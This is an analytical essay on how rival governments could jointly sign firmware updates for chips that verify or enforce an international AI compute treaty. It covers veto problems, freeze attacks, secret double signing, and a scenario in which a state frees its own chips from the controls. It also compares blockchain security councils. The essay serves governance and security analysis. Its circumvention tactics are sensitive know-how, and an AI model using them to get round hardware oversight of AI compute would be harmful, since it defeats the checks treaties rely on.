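| Root | The list of trusted keys for every role, including its own, and how many signatures each role needs |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files that devices may install |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists, so that an attacker cannot mix old lists with new ones |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, which an automated process signs afresh at frequent intervals |

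Each role has its own keys and threshold, and every signed list has an expiry date. A device looking for an update checks, in turn, that each list has enough valid signatures, that its version number has not gone down, and that it has not expired.

The expiry dates guard against a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps devices on an old version by hiding the new one. An attacker who controls the network connection can keep sending last year's lists, whose signatures are still valid. Without dates, the device would have no sign that anything newer existed. The timestamp expires quickly, so when fresh ones stop arriving, the device reports a possible freeze. The report does not deliver the update, since whoever controls the connection can always cut it.

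Expiry dates also work only if the device has the right time. The Update Framework lists wrong clocks among its open questions because many users seem to have them. Under a treaty, a government that wanted to stay on version 7 could deliberately set its clocks wrong, so Petrie and Aarne ask for a reliable clock in the guarantee processor itself.

A veto leaves devices on old firmware, as a freeze attack does, but The Update Framework would not detect it. If A refuses to sign version 8, no valid version 8 exists for anyone to hide. The timestamp correctly gives version 7 as the latest, so every check succeeds.

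Requiring every government to sign the timestamp as well would only give A more power. By withholding that signature too, A could make every chip report a freeze, or shut down if the designers had made it require a current timestamp to run. The governments could let a single automated server sign the timestamp, which is closer to what the specification intends. But the bloc that ran the server could keep pointing devices to the old snapshot until it expired, even after everyone had signed version 8.

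The specification's rule for replacing keys would be easier to borrow. A new root list needs signatures from enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones. If the old list requires two signatures and the new list requires three, a device accepts the change only with at least two from the old keys and three from the new. In a jointly governed device, this would prevent a switch to keys that nobody could use. It would not help the other governments remove an obstructive signer, because any group large enough to block a patch could also block its own removal.

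Lost keys would be a serious problem for the same reason. If an update needs every government's signature and one government's key is destroyed, the others cannot approve any more firmware, including firmware that would replace the missing key. Backup copies would reduce this risk, but each copy would give attackers another chance to steal the key. The Update Framework warns that if attackers obtain enough root keys to meet the threshold, safe recovery is nearly impossible.

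### Vendor and owner signatures in Caliptra and OpenTitan

Caliptra already has a 2-of-2 rule when the chip's fuses hold the owner's key. The vendor and the owner must both sign an update, so either can block it by refusing. According to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM code hashes a short header, which contains a hash of the rest of the firmware, and checks both parties' signatures against the header's hash. Each party signs once with a conventional method and once with a method designed to resist quantum computers, so the chip checks four signatures before it checks the version number.

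If a running chip receives an update that fails these checks, the ROM code keeps the existing firmware and records a non-fatal error. This prevents a faulty download from disabling the server, but it also means that blocking a patch causes no immediate disruption and the chip continues to run the flawed version.

OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, divides authority by layer. According to its *Secure Boot*, the "Silicon Creator", the organisation that set the chip up at manufacture, signs the early boot stages, and the "Silicon Owner" signs everything that runs later. Neither needs the other's signature for its own layer, but the owner can still obstruct the creator's updates. As OpenTitan describes the process, the owner's software writes new firmware to the chip and then requests the update, so an owner who never requests it will keep the creator's old code. Rival governments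 that divided a chip this way might still be able to block one another's patches, and each could plant a backdoor in its own layer without anyone else's approval.

OpenTitan's creator can also restrict a signature to particular chips by including details of the device in the data it signs. This would be dangerous in a jointly governed device, because if each government could restrict its own signature, A could approve version 8 only for A's chips.

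Commercial designs can also rely on someone to break a deadlock. Under OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the previous owner or the Silicon Creator must endorse a new owner's keys. A chip can still end up with no owner and no way to accept one, and then another party with special authority over the chip must recover it. Rival governments would first have to agree on a party they all trusted with that authority.

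A vendor and an owner normally both want flaws fixed, and a vendor that refused to sign patches would lose customers. An owner's veto also affects only its own machines. If one cloud company refuses to sign a Caliptra patch, other companies can still install it because they have their own keys. In the version of the shared device that requires every party's signature, A's refusal leaves B's and C's chips unpatched too.

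Governments could copy this part of Caliptra by requiring k-of-n approval for each update, plus the signature of the government on whose territory the chip is located. If k is less than n, A could keep unwelcome rules off its own chips but could not stop B from patching. A could also leave its own chips on version 7, though their attestations would normally show it. This arrangement might suit an agreement that uses the chips only to verify what governments do. If the chips were supposed to enforce the rules, every government could exempt itself from new ones.

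## Why a signer might block or delay a patch

A government that has not signed a patch may be protecting a flaw it uses, holding out for something in return, worrying that the patch contains a backdoor, or waiting for its own officials to finish checking the code. The chips stay on the old firmware in every case. The other governments need to know the reason, since they might reasonably wait for a slow ministry but not for a government that is using the flaw to break into their data centres.

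### Keeping a flaw open

Suppose A has been using the flaw in version 7 for a year when B finds it and writes version 8. Refusing to sign version 8 has limited value to A, because B and C now know about the flaw. If A was using it to hide a forbidden training run, B and C will stop believing attestations from version 7 and will probably ask for inspections. A has more to gain by refusing if it was using the flaw to read data in B's and C's data centres, because that attack keeps working until B and C get new firmware onto their chips or find a workaround.

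There seems to be no public case of a government blocking a patch to protect a flaw it was exploiting. The closest example may be a British law that helps the police and intelligence agencies keep access they already have. Under the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, a minister can order a telecoms or postal company that has helped with surveillance to warn the government before making certain changes to its services. The company must give the warning a reasonable time in advance and may not reveal that the order exists. Ministers have had this power since 20 June 2025.

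Under another part of the Act, a company that contests an order to retain data or maintain a means of access need not comply while the government reviews the order, but during the review it must not make changes that would weaken existing access.

In January 2024, while Parliament was debating the bill, Apple objected that it could let Britain secretly block new protections for customers everywhere, according to the BBC's *Apple says UK could 'secretly veto' global privacy tools*. ITIF's *The IPA Amendments Bill Questions the UK's Ambition to Be a Leader* (2024) quotes the trade association techUK, which argued that the advance warning and the freeze would together give the government a veto of unlimited length.

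The UK government replied in the policy paper *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* that a warning gives ministers no power to delay or alter a change, and that "we would never stop a security patch". The point about warnings is true but doesn't address techUK's concern that a warning would give ministers time to issue an order, and that the freeze would then apply if the company contested the order.

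Later rules partly addressed this objection. *The Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025* limit a review to 180 days unless the government, a judicial commissioner and the company all agree to extend it. They also remove the duty to warn for any change that fixes a defect without altering the software's intended functions. The UK government has said it does not intend the freeze to affect security patches, but that is weaker than an exemption.

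Under the exemption, people decide what counts as fixing a defect. A treaty could likewise require A to sign any update that only fixed a defect, but A could argue that version 8 did more than that, and the chips could not check whether A was right.

### Holding out for a price

A government might also refuse to sign a patch because it wants something in return. Its threat is strongest when delay hurts the others more than it hurts itself, perhaps because it has quietly filtered attacks out of its own networks. The stakes are higher if firmware expires. In the arrangement Aarne and Petrie describe for chips that enforce rules, each firmware version might last three months, and a chip without a newer version by then would lock down. They warn that a signer could use this to extract excessive concessions.

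One argument for letting a state use blocked patches as leverage is that it might force other governments to share AI's benefits more fairly or accept stricter safety rules. That may be a reason to let states hold up new rules, but it is a poor reason to leave every country's chips open to attack, including those of the states that want a fairer share.

In 2019 the US government interrupted and then partly restored the supply of patches for a rival's products. On 16 May the Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of companies that could not receive American technology without a licence. This threatened the Android updates that Google supplied for Huawei's phones, and made it legally risky for Americans to tell Huawei about flaws in its equipment. Four days later the department issued a 90-day licence that allowed support for existing networks and phones, including security patches, and let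 people report flaws to Huawei. The department renewed the licence several times before letting it lapse in August 2020, but kept a narrower permission for security research on networks already in operation.

Washington could use the wider restrictions as leverage, and a week after they took effect, President Trump said that Huawei might become part of a trade deal with China. But the Commerce Department almost immediately exempted patches and flaw reports, partly because rural American telephone companies used Huawei equipment and would have suffered too. Each exemption lasted at most 90 days, so Huawei's customers could never be sure that the patches would continue. The department was also controlling exports, whereas A would be withholding a signature. Nothing public suggests that Washington demanded anything in return for the patches themselves.

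### Suspecting a backdoor

A may refuse to sign because it sincerely doubts that the patch is safe. A valid signature doesn't make an update safe. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had inserted a backdoor into updates for Orion, a network management program. Its maker, SolarWinds, had signed the updates without noticing the backdoor, and up to 18,000 customers had installed them. If A's engineers can't work out why B changed a particular line of code, refusing to sign is the cautious choice.

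The two American encryption standards that Aarne and Petrie cite as suspect turned out differently. The NSA influenced the design of DES in the 1970s, and outsiders suspected that some unexplained tables of numbers in it hid a backdoor. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful new attack on such ciphers and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. The designers had known about the attack and kept it secret. The standard's short key, which the NSA had favoured, was a real weakness, however. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, also contained unexplained numbers, and these probably did hide a backdoor. The US standards agency withdrew the method in 2014 after documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to the NSA.

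For years, outsiders had no good way to distinguish a secret repair from a secret backdoor. B could reduce suspicion by explaining every line of version 8, but A and C would then learn exactly how to exploit version 7.

Even a long-standing arrangement for reviewing code may lapse. In 2003, Microsoft began letting the Chinese government examine its source code to reassure officials that Windows was secure. A Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025) quotes a Microsoft spokesman saying that the company's review centres in China have long been closed and that nobody has visited one since 2019.

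### Slow approval at home

Several agencies in A may have to approve version 8 before anyone can use A's key, and a short-staffed laboratory may be the only reason for the delay. Security experts warned of such "bureaucratic hurdles" to patching in an open letter to the British government about its surveillance bill, Computer Weekly reported.

A reviewer can also have good reasons to be slow, because a patch can cause new problems. In January 2018 technology companies announced Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the way most modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next. They let an attacker read memory belonging to other programs. Art Manion, who worked on coordinating such disclosures at Carnegie Mellon University, told a Senate committee about faulty repairs. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) lists Intel updates that made machines unstable and Windows updates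 that stopped some AMD computers from starting. An early Meltdown patch for Windows 7 contained a mistake that let any user take complete control of the computer.

Manion advised operators of safety-critical systems not to install anything without significant testing. A's ministry could cite that advice to defend a three-month review of version 8, and the review might be justified.

### How reviewing a patch gives away the flaw

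Whatever A's motive, it already knows what the flaw is, because B had to send it version 8 for review. A's engineers can compare the new code with the old to see where the mistake was. If version 8 adds a check that a setting is locked, version 7 evidently lacks that check. Withholding the source code would not help B much, since engineers can also compare the finished firmware.

Meltdown partly came out this way. Developers work on Linux in public, so their defence against the flaw was visible in late 2017, weeks before the planned announcement. The defence slowed computers down, and nobody had explained why it was urgent. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote to a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and the reason he gave strongly hinted at the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on 2 January. According to its article *Intel alerted Chinese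 cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018), the announcement came the next day instead of on 9 January.

By then the embargo had lasted about six months, and Intel had told some large customers about the flaws, including Chinese ones. Lenovo acknowledged that it had worked on the problem with its partners in advance, and a person familiar with Alibaba said it had known too. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reports that the Senate committee confirmed that Huawei had also been told early.

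An official at the US Department of Homeland Security said the department had learned of the flaws from the news. But MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* quotes the committee's chairman as saying that IBM reported contacting the US government before the flaws were announced.

Intel gave two somewhat inconsistent explanations for its silence. It said the news broke before it could brief the government as planned. It also said, according to iTnews' *Intel kept US infosec officials in the dark about chip flaws*, that it saw no need to tell the authorities because no hackers had exploited the flaws.

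Nobody has publicly established that the Chinese government learned about the flaws from these companies. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, said this was almost certain because the authorities routinely monitor such communications. Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018) reports that witnesses at the Senate hearing thought it likely. Alibaba called the idea baseless, and Lenovo pointed to its confidentiality agreement with Intel. China's 48-hour reporting rule did not yet exist, and no public evidence shows that China used the flaws during the embargo.

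In 2025, a leak only a few days before a patch may have done much more damage. That May, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies early details of such flaws so they can protect customers quickly. Babu's *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* reports that members of the programme received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July, the day before it released a patch.

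The SharePoint patch was incomplete. Attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, one of which also spread ransomware.

Dustin Childs, who worked for the contest's organiser, thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the notices to build an attack. The timing supports him, since attackers could not have learned about the flaw from the patch, which came out the next day. But they might have found it independently or stolen it from somewhere else. A Microsoft spokesman spoke of "multiple working theories". Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that the company would not disclose the status of its investigation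 and that Beijing denied involvement in the hacking.

The suspicion rests partly on earlier cases. Microsoft expelled a Chinese member of the programme in 2012, accusing it of leaking, and suspected at least two others in 2021. *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (The Wire China, 2025) notes that another Chinese member, Qi An Xin, owned 13% of i-Soon, a company that hacks for hire. None of this shows whether anyone leaked the SharePoint notices.

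When Microsoft cut back its notices to firms in countries with compulsory reporting, it could withhold even a general description until the patch came out, because it could release the patch without anyone's approval. B can't hide version 8 from A until release day, because A must sign it first.

Suppose B submits version 8 on 1 March, C signs after ten days, and A takes ninety. For nearly three months, A can attack B's and C's chips through a flaw it may not have known about before B submitted the patch. B and C can attack A's chips in the same way, but only A decides how long this goes on. The delay can continue even after A signs. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could put off installing an update until the others had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rules.

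The prospect of a long review also gives B a reason not to report flaws. In the earlier model, a state that keeps quiet about a flaw has an expected loss of p × D a year, where D is the yearly damage if a rival knows about the flaw and p is the chance that it does. Submitting a patch for joint review raises p to 1 until the patch is in place. If p was 30%, B's expected loss over a three-month review is 0.25D, the same as over ten months of keeping quiet. Its expected loss over a one-year stall is the same as over three years and four months of keeping quiet. This assumes that B has no workaround and that A is willing to attack, but B would have to plan for both. If B therefore hoards more flaws, it will have more to lose when A submits a patch for one of them, and more reason to refuse to sign.

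### What a refusal reveals

A's refusal doesn't prove that A knew about the flaw before B reported it, because every reviewer knows about it now. A refusal is also usually weak evidence that A was already using the flaw. Suppose B starts with a 10% estimate that A was using it, and thinks A would refuse 80% of the time if it was and 30% of the time if it wasn't. After a refusal, B should raise its estimate to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%.

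If innocent refusals happened only 2% of the time, the same refusal would raise the estimate to 82%. A government that planned to protect its flaws could therefore make its refusals less suspicious by delaying every patch, including those it had no objection to. It might also sign a patch promptly because it had a second flaw it could use, so a quick signature doesn't prove much either.

B and C could probably learn more by taking A's stated reason seriously and seeing how it responds:

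| Possible motive | What B and C could try | Signs that this is the real motive |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a flaw in use | Invite A to write its own patch | A keeps finding new objections, or its patch leaves the flaw partly open |
| Wanting a concession | Offer some of what A wants | A signs soon afterwards, though the code hasn't changed |
| Suspecting a backdoor | Explain the code, or invite A to write its own patch | A objects to particular lines and signs once B changes them |
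| Slow approval | Ask for a date and compare it with A's record | A takes about as long as it usually does and keeps to the date |

The invitation to write a patch is probably the most useful of these tests, because a government that only feared a backdoor should welcome it. But it would take time, because B and C would have to review A's code, and an overworked ministry might fail the test as easily as a dishonest one. A may also have several motives at once. Its engineers could sincerely suspect a backdoor while its intelligence service was glad of the delay, and the officials who explained the refusal to B and C might not know that anyone was using the flaw.

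### A signer that has freed its own chips

Aarne and Petrie describe a worse possibility for agreements enforced through chips whose firmware expires. A signer could find a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign any update, so everyone else's chips would lock when their firmware expired.

Suppose A owns 40% of the computing power under the agreement, B and C own the other 60%, and all three must sign each update.

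| Date | What happens | A's working chips | B's and C's working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Everyone installs version 7, which expires at the end of March | 40% | 60% |
| February | A finds a flaw that lets a chip ignore the rules and the expiry date, and uses it on a quarter of its chips | 40% | 60% |
| 15 March | B and C sign version 8; A refuses, citing a possible backdoor | 40% | 60% |
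| 1 April | Version 7 expires | 10% | None |

A has given up three quarters of its own computing power, but it now has all that is left. Because most of its chips have locked too, it can present itself as another victim of the deadlock. B and C might notice that some of A's data centres were still using a lot of electricity, but by then their own chips would be useless.

B and C would have few good options. If they met A's demands, A would sign only a version that left its bypass working. They could fall back on older chips outside the agreement, if they had kept enough of them. If they opened the locked devices to remove the controls, the devices would wipe their keys. If the agreement used the chips only for verification, B's and C's machines would at least keep running when A refused to sign.

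Aarne and Petrie's model of whether states would keep to an agreement gives some idea of how much this matters. They set the value of cooperation at 1. Cheating first pays if

W × (1 − d) × q > 1,

where W is the value of winning an AI race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first cheater wins. With their example values of W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cheating pays only if q is above 0.74. They think quick detection could keep q below this, because the other side would abandon its own restraint as soon as it found out.

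B and C can't join a race if their chips are locked. If this raised q to 0.95, cheating would be worth 1.28 to A, and the chance of catastrophe would have to be about 30% to make cheating unattractive to A. These numbers are illustrative, but Aarne and Petrie also expect q to be higher when chips enforce the rules.

Much depends on how A gets around the controls. If its engineers have to open every enclosure by hand, A can free only a few chips at a time, and inspectors may catch it before it has enough to be worth the risk. A firmware flaw could let A free a whole data centre very quickly. The model also leaves out what B and C might do without their chips, such as imposing sanctions on A or threatening force. They might well treat the shutdown of their AI industries as an attack. A more cautious A might settle for a short refusal and a modest concession, and save the bypass for later.

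## Update rules that limit a veto

Because major states would probably insist on a veto, most proposals keep some form of it and try to limit the harm it does. Each proposal should be judged on whether an urgent patch would reach the chips and on what it would newly allow a hostile government to do.

### Firmware that expires

Aarne and Petrie's basic design gives every major state or bloc a veto. Each signed update contains an expiry date, which the chip checks against an internal clock. Their main example is a lifetime of three months, but they suggest closer to one month for the first few versions, so that owners would soon have to install fixes for early bugs. The signers could lengthen the lifetime as the firmware became more stable, and shorten it again if AI began changing so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

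Expiry deals with owners who are slow to install a patch. Once all three blocs have signed version 8, an owner who prefers version 7 can keep it for one month or three at most. But expiry can't make A sign. If A refuses, version 7 expires with no replacement and every chip locks down. Nobody can then steal data through the flaw, but few governments would consider this a repair, because the chips no longer work.

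Short lifetimes also make it more likely that the chips will lock by accident, because the blocs must sign more renewals. Suppose each bloc has a 99% chance of signing a routine renewal on time, independently of the others. Three-month lifetimes need four renewals a year, and the chance that all three blocs sign all four on time is 0.99¹², or 89%. With one-month lifetimes it is 0.99³⁶, or 70%, so the chips would have a 30% chance of locking at some point in the year.

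### Extending the old version

To avoid a lock-down, Aarne and Petrie would let some signers extend the current firmware when not all of them agree on the next version. One signature might be enough, or the rule might require a majority. If any two of the three blocs can extend the firmware, the yearly risk of an accidental lock-down with one-month firmware lifetimes falls from 30% to about 0.4%.

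An extension also protects B and C if A has freed its own chips from the controls and then refuses to sign anything. B and C can extend version 7 to keep their data centres working. But an extension changes only the expiry date, not the code, so if A can use the flaw to attack B's chips, it can keep doing so for as long as the extensions last. Extensions may even make a patch less likely, because a lock-down that would also stop A's own chips is one of the few things that might push A to sign.

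If an extension needs signatures from two of the three blocs, any two can threaten to let all the chips lock unless the third gives them what they want. Requiring only one signature removes that threat but means a single bloc can cheat.

### Signing two versions at once

Suppose the three blocs agree on a version 8 that tightens the limit on training. A signs it publicly, then secretly signs an extension of version 7 for use in a few of its own data centres. The chips there accept the extension as valid and keep applying the old rules, because they cannot detect that version 8 exists.

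Requiring more signatures for an extension would force A to find an accomplice. Attestation would also help, since the other blocs could demand proof that A's chips were running version 8, and rollback protection would then stop A from returning to version 7. But Aarne and Petrie point out that A could report some chips as lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre, and nobody would expect an attestation from a lost chip.

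They also suggest locking each bloc's private signing key inside a guarantee processor, the same kind of security chip that guards the AI chips. This processor would put a serial number or timestamp on everything it signed, keep a record, and reject any version or extension whose lifetime conflicted with one it had already signed. If A had signed version 8 to take effect on 15 March, its processor would not extend version 7 past that date. If A had secretly extended version 7 until December, the processor would not sign version 8, and A would have to give B and C some explanation.

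Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and some of them look difficult. A sensible government would keep a backup of its key in a second device, but unless the two devices shared one record, A could sign version 8 with the first and the extension with the second. The remedy also relies on the kind of hardware whose flaws are the problem. A government that had secretly learned to extract keys from a guarantee processor could extract its own and sign whatever it liked.

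### Fallback rules and rules that can only loosen

When its firmware expired, a chip could switch to a restrictive set of fallback rules instead of locking. These rules would still allow any computation below a certain size. Aarne and Petrie compare this guarantee to a bill of rights because no later update could remove it. If the fallback rules allowed most uses other than AI research, the signers might not need extensions.

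A fallback reduces the harm from a blocked patch but doesn't unblock it, and any flaw in code that the fallback also uses stays open. A fallback that states found tolerable would also reduce the pressure on A to sign. The main advantage of a fallback may be political, because a state might accept rules that let others outvote it if it could always decline the new version and use the fallback instead. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this if it shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely, and they expect a fallback to be very hard to build into early devices.

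Another idea is a ratchet that only lets the rules become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to let owners choose whether to update, since they will then install only versions that benefit them. This protects A from hostile new rules, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it can't force anyone to install a security patch. A would refuse a version 8 that closed the hole it was using to exceed the training limit, though B would install one that protected its data centres from attack.

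A ratchet also has to start from strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments banning all large computations on the new chips after a serious AI accident, then adding exceptions as they learn what is safe. But better algorithms might eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent the signers from lowering the limit.

Ideally, the device would reject any future rule that favoured one state over another. Nobody knows how to specify this condition precisely enough for a chip to check.

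The remaining option is to accept the veto. If AI could endanger everyone, its development should arguably go ahead only with every major power's consent, and a lock-down would mean that consent had ended. Aarne and Petrie think the veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for AI research, while chips running finished models, especially in critical systems, stayed on something like the fallback rules. Accepting the veto is the worst of the options for handling patches, because a disagreement over one line of code could shut down AI research worldwide.

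### Security councils on blockchains

Blockchain networks have tried several of these rules with large sums of money at stake. Arbitrum and Optimism process transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Each has a security council, an elected group of key-holders who can help change the network's software quickly if someone finds a dangerous flaw. Taiko, a smaller network of the same type, has a council chosen by the company behind it.

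*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets out the rules for Arbitrum. The research group L2BEAT describes how all three networks work in practice in *Arbitrum One*, *OP Mainnet* and *Security Councils in Practice* (2026). People from L2BEAT have served on the Arbitrum and Optimism councils, so the group knows them well but is not independent of them.

| Network | Ordinary change | Emergency change |
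|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | Token-holders vote for it, or 9 of 12 council members sign; it then waits about 17 days, during which the council can cancel it | 9 of 12 sign; no wait; public report afterwards |
| Optimism | 5 of 7 technical reviewers approve; 7 days for community bodies to veto; then 10 of 13 council members and the Optimism Foundation sign | 10 of 13 and the Foundation sign; no review or veto period; public report afterwards |
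| Taiko | 5 of 9 sign; a delay, during which token-holders can veto | 7 of 9 sign; no delay; the text stays encrypted until it takes effect |

None of these networks requires fewer signatures for an emergency change than for an ordinary one, and Taiko requires more. Arbitrum once did too. A proposal on Tally, a site where token-holders vote, describes an earlier arrangement in which nine members could make a change instantly, while seven could make one that took effect after 13 days. Presumably more members had to approve an instant change because nobody outside the council would have time to catch a bad one. Proposals for a shared chip, by contrast, tend to require fewer signatures for urgent repairs. The networks can use a high threshold because almost every council member wants the flaw fixed.

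These networks also create vetoes on purpose. To earn L2BEAT's middle rating, a network's council must have at least eight members, and at least 75% of them must approve a change. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* counts all the keys that belong to one organisation as a single member. Base, a network run by the Coinbase exchange, adds in its *Security Council* document that enough members to block a change must come from outside the main operator. If six of eight members must approve a change, at least three must be outsiders. Arbitrum's constitution recommends that no organisation hold more than three of its council's twelve seats, because four members could block any decision.

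The outsiders therefore have a veto as a group, which stops the company running the network from changing it at will, but no single organisation has one. Each major state in a treaty would want its own veto. Blocs A, B and C would also fail L2BEAT's test, because three members are too few whatever the threshold.

### How quickly the councils act

On 13 October 2025, Arbitrum's council made an emergency change in just over two hours. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), someone had triggered a bug on a test network, and the same bug could have made the main network's computers disagree about its state. The foundation alerted the council at 12:23 pm, and 11 of the 12 members were available for a call by 12:45. Engineers sent them the change at 1:48, and it took effect at 2:30. The change gave one setting a new value, which the members checked themselves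 without an outside audit.

Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a flaw in the network's update system. Anyone could have sent a message removing the permission through which approved upgrades reach Ethereum, which would have stopped token-holders' upgrades from working. The council learned of the flaw at 00:24 on 22 May 2026 and fixed it at 18:50 on 24 May, about 66 hours later. Signing took the last 40 minutes. The delay was less dangerous than it sounds, because any such message had to wait seven days in a queue, and the council could have restored the permission afterwards.

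L2BEAT estimates that council actions take at least 24 hours on average, and typically more. One of the two cases was faster than that and the other was slower. Ordinary changes take weeks. Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* concerns an upgrade that fixed two bugs, found in testing, before they could affect the main network. Token-holders began voting on 16 July 2026, and L2BEAT recorded the change 34 days later, on 19 August.

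Both emergency changes were tiny, and the people approving them trusted each other reasonably well. A patch to the firmware of a root of trust would usually involve more code and more testing. AMD, which needed no co-signers, took 83 days to fix its microcode flaw. Still, the councils show that collecting many signatures can be quick when the signers want the same thing.

### Fewer signatures for repairs

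Petrie and Aarne want their device to be able to require different signers for different kinds of update. If a rule change needed signatures from all three blocs and a repair needed them from any two, B and C could install version 8 over A's objections. But a chip still can't tell whether new code is only a repair.

Under the highest rating in L2BEAT's framework, a council may intervene only when the network itself has detected an error, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. A chip could apply a similar rule to a few flaws. Attestation assumes that different firmware produces different hashes, so two different images with the same hash would prove that the hash function had failed, and any chip could check this. No such proof exists for the flaw behind Fabricked, which was a missing check on a lock. Even where a proof exists, it would show only that something needed repair,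 and B and C could still add a backdoor to the patch.

It may be more practical to limit what a two-signature update can do, whatever its purpose. Arbitrum gives some narrow powers to small programs. One can set the network's basic fee only between two fixed limits, and anyone can remove its authority after a certain date. In May 2026 the council blocked only the one message that could exploit the flaw and left the full repair of the faulty program to a later ordinary upgrade.

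A shared chip could have a list of features that any two blocs could switch off for 30 days. If the flaw in version 7 were in a remote maintenance tool, B and C could disable the tool everywhere while A kept reviewing version 8. The chip could confirm that the order to disable it contained no new code, so the order couldn't hide a backdoor. B and C might still abuse the rule by switching off something that mainly A used, and the rule wouldn't help with a flaw in the boot ROM or the signature check. Still, for flaws in optional features, this looks like the least dangerous way around a veto.

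### When silence counts as consent

Under an ordinary signature rule, a government that does nothing blocks the patch. A waiting period can reverse the effect of inaction. Once an ordinary upgrade on Arbitrum has begun its wait, it takes effect unless nine council members sign to cancel it. L2BEAT considers this a strength because token-holders can protect their decisions by electing a few sympathetic members, who only have to not sign the cancellation.

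Suppose version 8 takes effect 14 days after B and C sign it unless A files a signed objection. A slow review by an overworked ministry in A would then no longer hold up the patch. A could still block it, but would have to object openly and couldn't later claim that it was still reading the code. If the rule required two objections instead of one, A couldn't block the patch alone.

The new danger is that A might miss something. B could submit a long and complicated update just before a national holiday in A, or several at once. A longer waiting period would give A's engineers more time, but it would also give attackers more time to use a flaw that all the reviewers now know about. Optimism's *Security Council Charter v0.1* provides for a 14-day delay even on emergency upgrades, during which the Foundation can veto them. Optimism once planned to introduce the delay in a later phase and to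 deal with critical flaws by allowing a wider pause on withdrawals. L2BEAT reports that upgrades still take effect as soon as both parties have signed.

A chip would also have trouble verifying that nobody had objected. Blockchain users can all check the same public record, but B could hide A's objection from its own chips, much as a freeze attack hides an update, and the chips would then install version 8 on day 14. To prevent this, each chip would need a recent signed statement that no objection existed, and the blocs would have to agree on who issued it.

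### Emergency patches that lapse

B and C might instead install version 8 at once, but it would lapse after 90 days unless all three blocs ratified it. Blockchain networks already put time limits on some emergency powers. The Optimism Foundation can stop withdrawals by itself, but the pause ends after three months unless the security council extends it. (L2BEAT's July 2026 article gave six months.) ENS, a naming service on Ethereum, set its council's power to cancel decisions to expire on 24 July 2026. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council* records that members approved a two-year renewal in a non-binding vote. They then rejected the binding version, which avsa.eth proposed in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*. A power that needs renewal can evidently lapse even when most voters support it in principle.

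L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* uses Scroll, where a small group could pause the network indefinitely, to show why it matters that a pause can end. If lifting the pause had required a council majority, a minority could have kept the network frozen by refusing to sign. Scroll gave a minority the power to lift the pause, and L2BEAT considers automatic expiry a good alternative.

A patch is much harder to undo. If version 8 lapsed, returning to version 7 would restore the flaw, and rollback protection would block it anyway, so the chips would have to lock or drop to their fallback rules. A would therefore get its veto back after 90 days, when the flaw would be widely known. B and C could issue another emergency patch on day 89, but if they could do that indefinitely, they would never need ratification.

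Expiry also does not undo what a patch has already done. In April 2026, thieves moved money stolen from a project called KelpDAO onto the Arbitrum network. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council froze it. In a single step, the council changed the network's software so that it could impersonate the thieves' account, moved the funds out of their reach, and restored the original software without reversing the transfer. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* valued the funds at over $71 million and reported that law enforcement had provided information about the thieves' identity.

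Most people who replied to the foundation's post approved of the action, but several asked what would stop the council from using the power in a less clear-cut case. Arbitrum's constitution reserves emergency action for a "true security emergency" and gives a critical flaw as its example. This action fixed no flaw in Arbitrum, and A would notice that a power meant for urgent repairs had been used against one user. Even if an emergency patch expired on schedule, a backdoor in it might need only hours to copy A's AI models.

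L2BEAT also warns that an attacker could manufacture an emergency to rush a council into signing something malicious. B could do the same to C by exaggerating how soon criminals were likely to exploit the flaw.

### Governments are not council members

Arbitrum has a waiting period partly so that users who dislike a change can withdraw their money before it takes effect. Token-holders considered lengthening one stage of it from three days to eight. The proposal, published on Goverland, was meant to give users more time to leave and the council more time to stop a malicious change. A government can't replace the chips in its data centres in eight days, and under the agreement it may have no other advanced chips to use.

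Council members are also supposed to be independent. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* recommends impartial members and would allow at most three of the twelve to hide their real names, one fewer than needed to block a decision. The networks can replace members who don't do their job. Optimism automatically removes signers after a little over three months of inactivity and hands control to its Foundation if fewer than eight remain. Rival states have no foundation they all trust, and automatically removing A for not signing would effectively abolish its veto.

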